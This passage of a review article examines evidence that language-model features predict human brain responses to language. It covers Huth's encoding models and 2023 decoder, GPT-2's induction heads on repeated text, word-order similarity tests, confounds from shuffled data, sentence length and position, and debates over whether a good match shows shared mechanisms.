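The rotated features XR are mixtures of the questions that give exactly the same predictions but have different weights, and so different maps. Knowing that some voxels have a high weight for "journey" doesn't explain why they do or what the voxels compute. Nastase also points out that visual areas get positive weights for a question about introspection in people who are only listening. This objection applies equally to language-model features, and Nastase extends it to traditional experiments that label one brain area at a time.

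The questions do less well on recordings that are faster than fMRI. Singh and colleagues used them, along with features describing the sound, to predict responses from 1,268 electrodes in nine people listening to a podcast. The combined model roughly matched GPT-2 XL's features at many time lags. Nastase notes that without the sound features, the questions were among the worst predictors. Microsoft's project page says the questions outperform opaque models on electrode data too, but these results don't support that claim. The questions may succeed with fMRI partly because its slow signal blurs several words together, which favours features that describe a whole phrase.

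### Repeated text

The studies above are about which information models and brains share. Testing whether they process it in the same way requires a situation where different mechanisms would lead to different behaviour. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) created one in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* by repeating passages word for word.

The researchers presented five passages of roughly 50 to 100 words from transcribed stories, each two to four times in a row. One hundred people recruited online saw the words one at a time. About every 13 words, the display stopped and they had to guess the next word. The researchers gave the same texts to GPT-2 Small and compared its accuracy with the people's at each tested word.

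When one passage was first presented, GPT-2's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.87, in line with earlier reports that the two predict words similarly. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while GPT-2 was nearly perfect after a single presentation. This explains some of the fall in correlation, because near-perfect accuracy varies too little to correlate strongly with anything. The gap in accuracy is a clearer sign that people and GPT-2 remember text differently.

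Vaidya and colleagues traced GPT-2's performance to induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets the model draw on earlier words. An induction head finds the last time the current word occurred and draws on the word that followed it. In a repeated passage, that word is also the one that comes next. This behaviour appears sharply in the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers and continues in the later ones.

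The researchers then tried to make the model forget. For a word k places back, they added

α · k^(−exp(β))

to the score that determines how much attention the word gets. They fitted α and β for each head in a layer, using people's answers on one passage, and tested the result on the other four. The power-law form comes from research on how human memory fades. In layer 6, the change raised the correlation on repeated presentations by about 0.2 and lowered it by only 0.03 on the first. But it also increased the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts words) on ordinary stories by more than 40%. Changing layer 9 worked better and raised perplexity by only about 15%.

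Modifying layers before the sixth also helped a little, so induction heads may not be the whole explanation. The experiment measured guesses, not brain activity, and used five passages and a small model from 2019. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that the word predictions of mainstream models are moving further from people's as newer models appear. It attributes the growing gap partly to the models' near-perfect memory for earlier words. However, the paper makes a broader argument about prediction and does not repeat the 2023 experiment.

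### Who did what to whom

Word embeddings miss word order, which contextual representations were expected to capture. A good encoding score on stories doesn't establish that they capture it, because in stories a change in who did what usually comes with a change in vocabulary. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025; revised May 2026) separated who did what from vocabulary.

The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six groups of 18. Each group started from a sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details or substituted a word, while others swapped the roles, so that the director brought the cameraman to the equipment. Thirty people read every sentence, usually four times, in a high-resolution 7-tesla scanner.

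Fodor and colleagues used representational similarity analysis instead of fitting encoding models. The method measures how similar the brain's responses are for each pair of sentences, does the same for a model's representations, and correlates the two sets of similarities. The critical comparison covers the 918 pairs within the six groups, where the two sentences share most of their words. A separate group of 502 people rated sentence pairs for similarity in meaning.

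| How the model represents a sentence | Correlation with language-network responses | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer embedding (average result for five models) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Separate embeddings for the verb, the doer and other roles | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Graph of the relations between its parts | 0.047 | 0.533 |

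The word average does worst because, by design, many of the pairs that share the most words have swapped roles. The transformers do better but still overestimate how similar swapped sentences are. The researchers registered the order of the first three models in advance, which makes the result more credible.

The correlations are tiny, however, and people's ratings of meaning had almost no correlation with the brain responses. If the brain similarities mainly reflected meaning, the ratings ought to match them reasonably well. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the difference between rating pairs of sentences and reading single ones may partly explain the mismatch.

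The public reviews of *When word order matters* raise further problems. When the comparison includes all 5,778 sentence pairs, which vary in vocabulary as well as structure, a transformer matches the brain best. The role-based and graph models also correlate most strongly with the visual cortex, which suggests that the sentences' appearance plays a part. In reply, the researchers controlled for visual-cortex responses. This lowered the transformers' scores much more than those of the other two models, and the transformers no longer led when all pairs were included. Two ways of comparing the same graphs also gave correlations of opposite sign, so the results depend on the choice of similarity measure.

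Fodor and colleagues' claim is about which sentences have embeddings that lie close together. They don't claim that language models fail to track who did what. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 on the critical pairs, a higher correlation than any model in the table achieved. The role-based model also relies on GPT-4 to identify the roles.

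This similarity analysis is a stricter test than an encoding model because it compares embeddings without reweighting their dimensions. An encoding model's regression can give large weights to the few directions that matter and little or no weight to the rest, and Paris and Finn found that a small fraction of the dimensions is enough. A language model could therefore contain the role information that the brain uses and still do badly on the similarity test, if most of its other dimensions reflect which words are in the sentence.

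## What Huth has said in public, and the objections

Most of Huth's public remarks about language models and the brain date from 2023, when his group's language decoder drew wide press coverage. They range from a cautious account of what a prediction shows to a broader claim about how the brain processes language. Some are direct quotations, and others are reporters' summaries.

### Prediction as a test of theories

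Huth came to neuroscience through an interest in artificial intelligence. In the 2023 conversation with Wilson, Huth recalled being fascinated by Data, the android in Star Trek, and later deciding that a good way to build machines that think like humans is to find out how humans think.

In the same conversation, Huth called predicting the brain's responses to new natural stimuli "kind of a gold standard" for testing theories of how the brain works. The approach is attractive partly because it gives researchers a score they can keep trying to raise. Huth took a good score to mean only that the voxel is related to the features in some way, and added that spurious correlations occur and that the group tries various ways to explain them away.

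This kind of test is better at rejecting theories than at choosing between them. If a theory's features can't predict responses to new stories, that counts against the theory, but several theories may predict them equally well. Antonello and Huth's argument against predictive coding depends on this last point.

Huth suggested that most of the mapped areas become involved after the brain has linked words to meanings, which would help explain why damage to many of them doesn't destroy word meaning. He also suggested that because several patches of cortex respond to each topic, losing one may do little harm. Wilson suggested that if the first explanation is right, a person with a severe loss of comprehension after left-hemisphere damage should also lack the usual responses to meaning in the undamaged right hemisphere, because the words would not have been linked to meanings.

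### The decoder and the press

The 2023 decoder uses an encoding model to work out what a person heard. The researchers fit the encoding model, which is based on GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, to brain recordings of one person listening to 16 hours of stories. For a new recording, the decoder guesses many possible word sequences, predicts the brain's response to each, and keeps the sequences whose predicted responses best match the recording.

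One participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". Huth told Wilson that the decoder gets about 94% of the words wrong by the usual measure but often recovers the gist.

In *AI Is Unlocking the Human Brain's Secrets* (The Atlantic, May 2023), Huth described the apparent mind reading as "more of a parlor trick". Huth said the decoder was valuable mainly as "proof-of-principle" that language models "actually capture a lot about how the brain processes language". The reporter adds, in their own words, that the real value lies in predicting which parts of the brain respond to words.

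Huth's "proof-of-principle" remark is his strongest claim in these sources, but the decoder supports only part of it. The decoder ranks its guesses with an encoding model, so its success is much the same kind of evidence as a good encoding score. It shows that the model's features can distinguish one gist from another in a person's brain activity, but it does not show how the brain arrived at the gist.

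Huth sounded more careful in *What Can ChatGPT-like Language Models Tell Us About the Brain?*, Mesa's autumn 2023 article in The Scientist. Huth said that for the first time a system other than a human can do "something that looks like language", and called language models "just wildly useful". The clearest statement of caution attributed to Huth is Mesa's paraphrase that whether such a system is anything like a human brain remains an open question.

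Huth also told Mesa, "I'm a big proponent that it's all meaning." Mesa explains that the decoder worked with data from any part of the brain and picked up little syntax. Huth concluded from this that meaning matters more to the brain than syntax. The decoder's errors are weak evidence for this. For example, it often confused first and third person, but a listener who did so would lose track of the story, so the brain must register the difference somewhere. Either fMRI or the decoder fails to pick it up.

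Later statements are more cautious. In the abstract of a May 2025 conference talk, *Mapping and Decoding Language Representations from Human Cortex*, Huth (2025) describes patterns of brain activity that "relate to specific semantic categories" and says researchers can read this information out as language even when the original stimulus was not language. The Huth Lab website describes language models as a way to extract meaningful information from stories, and lists why they work so well as a research topic. Neither the abstract nor the website claims that models and brains compute in the same way.

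### Shuffled tests, sentence length and position

A gold standard based on prediction is only as reliable as the test of that prediction. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the three datasets behind Schrimpf and colleagues' influential comparison of models. They focused on two experiments in which people read short passages in the scanner, with one brain image per sentence.

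Earlier studies of these data had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into fitting and test sets. Brain images taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. After shuffling, a test sentence usually has neighbours from its own passage in the fitting set, so a regression can do well using only information about which passage the sentence came from.

Feghhi and colleagues tested how much this matters by constructing features with no linguistic content. They gave each sentence a list of numbers similar to those of nearby sentences in the same passage and unrelated to those of any other passage. With shuffled data, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL, the best model in the original comparison. When they kept passages whole, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers nearly reversed, and the middle layers went from worst to best.

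They then kept the passages whole and asked how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining success simpler features could explain. Their measure was

Ω = (1 − (R²(simple + GPT-2) − R²(simple)) / R²(GPT-2)) × 100%

where R² is the share of variance explained in the test data. If GPT-2 explains 3% of the variance by itself, and adding it to the simple features raises their total by 0.6 percentage points, then Ω is 80%.

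| Simple features | Ω, experiment 1 | Ω, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

For an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights, length and position alone accounted for 98% and 100%. Feghhi and colleagues give a more mundane explanation for the surprisingly good scores of untrained models, which other researchers had taken as a sign that the transformer design is itself brain-like. One of the network's operations gives each word's numbers a slightly positive average, so the total over a sentence grows with the sentence's length. The network also marks each word's position, even without training.

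The results were no better in the other two datasets. In electrode recordings of people reading single sentences, a word's position accounted for 82% of what the trained GPT-2 XL explained. In the third dataset, where people listened to stories, the model did no better than chance when whole stories were held out for testing.

### Do these problems affect Huth's results?

The shuffling problem doesn't apply, at least to the group's main results, because Huth's group tests its encoding models on a whole story that it didn't use to fit them. Nastase makes this point in a June 2025 entry in *Open reviews* about a later paper by the same critics. Nastase agrees with them about shuffling but worries that readers will take the criticism as an indictment of all encoding models.

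The later paper also found that the link between next-word prediction and encoding performance disappears in the three datasets when the test data are kept in one piece. Nastase replies that the link has appeared in larger datasets, including Antonello and Huth's, in which each person heard five hours of stories. So the finding Antonello and Huth set out to reinterpret doesn't depend on the flawed tests.

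Simple features are harder to dismiss, because properties such as speech rate could also help predict responses to a new story. Nastase notes that Huth and colleagues' 2016 study included word rate, phoneme rate and the phonemes themselves alongside the semantic features. Position is also a known problem in the group's own recordings, because the signal drifts at the start of each story. The 2023 scaling study left this drift out of its scores. Feghhi and colleagues argue that a language model could use the drift because it encodes position, while a plain word embedding could not.

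The design of the 2018 experiment partly guards against confounding by position in the story and speech rate. Jain and Huth's network received at most 20 words at a time, so beyond the opening words its input did not indicate how far into the story a word came. Their swapped-context control kept the words and their timing the same, yet performance fell markedly, which neither position nor speech rate can easily explain.

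Feghhi and colleagues did not test recordings like Huth's. They cite the public dataset from Huth's group as an example of one with much more data per person, where complex features may have a much larger advantage over simple ones. Their percentages therefore can't be applied to Huth's results, but their recommendation to fit the simple features first applies to any dataset.

A different weakness does affect Huth's tests. To reduce noise, the group often averages a person's responses to five or ten playings of the test story. The listener soon knows the story well, even though it is new to the encoding model. In an April 2026 entry in *Open reviews*, Nastase points out that averaging tends to remove the responses involved in making sense of something new. It might also favour models that are less sensitive to context. Nastase asked Singh and colleagues to report scores for the first playing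 alone, which would be noisier but closer to Huth's description of the gold standard.

### A robustness study

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, defends the match between models and brains against other doubts. The study compared 19 language models with recordings of six people reading 243 sentences. Each brain image had about 200,000 values, so with this few sentences a match might arise by chance. Parra reduced the images to 50 dimensions and found similar results. Two measures that compare the overall geometry of the representations, without fitting a regression, also supported the match.

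Parra then tested three models with a similar design that were trained on protein data instead of text. They didn't match the brain, so the transformer design alone isn't enough to produce the match. Removing word-order information from the language models lowered their scores by up to 0.4.

The study does less to rule out simple features as an explanation. Its 243 sentences come from the second of the two reading experiments that Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed, where sentence length and position accounted for 61% of what GPT-2 XL explained. Parra didn't fit these as competing features. Some of the drop after removing word-order information could come from losing information about sentence length, though it may also mean that sentence structure matters, as Parra suggests. For models that predict the next word, Parra averaged the numbers over all the words in a sentence, and an average of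 position markers depends on how many words there are.

The protein comparison has a similar gap. Parra read out the protein models from a single summary marker, as with the language models that fill in missing words, but read out the next-word models differently. The comparison is therefore less informative about the next-word models, which had the highest scores.

### What a good match leaves open

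Even a score free of confounds would not show how the brain processes language. Francisco Pereira, whose team recorded the reading experiments, told The Atlantic that a language model's representations need not have anything to do with the brain's. Two systems can obtain the same information about a sentence by different procedures, and an encoding model tests only for the information.

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) assesses the claim that language models are models of human language, using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for explaining a mind. Resnik judges the claim problematic at the level of the problem the mind solves, poorly motivated at the level of the procedure and representations it uses, and clearly false at the level of its physical machinery. Resnik considers language models good candidates for tools, but thinks calling them cognitive models overstates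 the case. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) is more accommodating, accepting that a correlation can't establish a shared mechanism but treating the match between models and brains as "a valuable intermediate level of evidence" that can narrow down theories of language.

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) go further in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, proposing that brains and language models have arrived at a similar format for representing language. They argue that in both, a word in context is a pattern of activity across many simple units. That pattern is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the word's relations to other words are distances and directions in that space. In their view, sounds, grammar and meaning all share this format, with no separate system of rules for each.

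Their examples show why they find rules inadequate. English speakers say "he made her sad" and "he drove her crazy", but not "he drove her sad". A linguist might look for a concise rule behind the difference, but a language model learns it from use, the same way it learns regular and irregular past tenses.

Besides the encoding scores, this case draws on neuroscientists' findings that similar population codes occur throughout the brain and that many neurons respond to mixtures of features. It also draws on language models' ability to handle everyday language, which systems built on hand-written rules never managed. But Nastase and colleagues write that an encoding model doesn't by itself show that the brain uses "a similar architecture or algorithm", and they acknowledge large differences in circuitry, learning and training data.

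Nastase and colleagues' narrower claim about format is still difficult to test with encoding models. Singh and colleagues' 35 yes/no answers are almost the opposite of a continuous, high-dimensional code, yet they predict fMRI responses roughly as well as a language model's features do. The questions did much worse on electrode recordings, which fits the claim better. But they may just miss detail that faster recordings pick up, and a longer list of discrete features might capture it.

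Nastase and colleagues themselves give a good reason for caution. Researchers can recover something like a grammatical tree from a language model's attention heads, but this doesn't show that the heads compute with trees. Likewise, finding a language model's features in a voxel doesn't show that the brain computes with them. Nastase and colleagues also show, level by level, that language models differ from rule-based systems, but this isn't enough to show that the models work like brains, because a system without rules can still work quite differently from a brain.

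Huth's claims are mostly weaker than the position Resnik attacks. The podcast remarks are about information that correlates with brain activity. The remarks in The Atlantic and The Scientist are about how the brain processes language, but neither describes a procedure that brains and models share. "Capture a lot" is vague and could mean that the models contain much of the same information, and "it's all meaning" is about what the brain keeps track of.

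In the April 2026 review, Nastase cites Antonello and Huth and agrees that prediction performance alone can't settle how a language model's other properties relate to the brain. Nastase and Huth disagree more about which models to pursue. Singh, Antonello, Huth and their colleagues call language-model features a "black box" and prefer questions that a person can read. Nastase calls the "black box" label a "silly stereotype", because researchers can inspect every number in a language model and alter its workings in ways that are impossible with a human brain. Unlike a list of questions, the features also have a role in a system that produces language.

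Access to the numbers is an advantage for experiments, but the numbers are still hard to understand. Alona Fyshe, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Alberta, told Mesa that in some ways she knows exactly what a neural network is doing, and in others she has "no idea".
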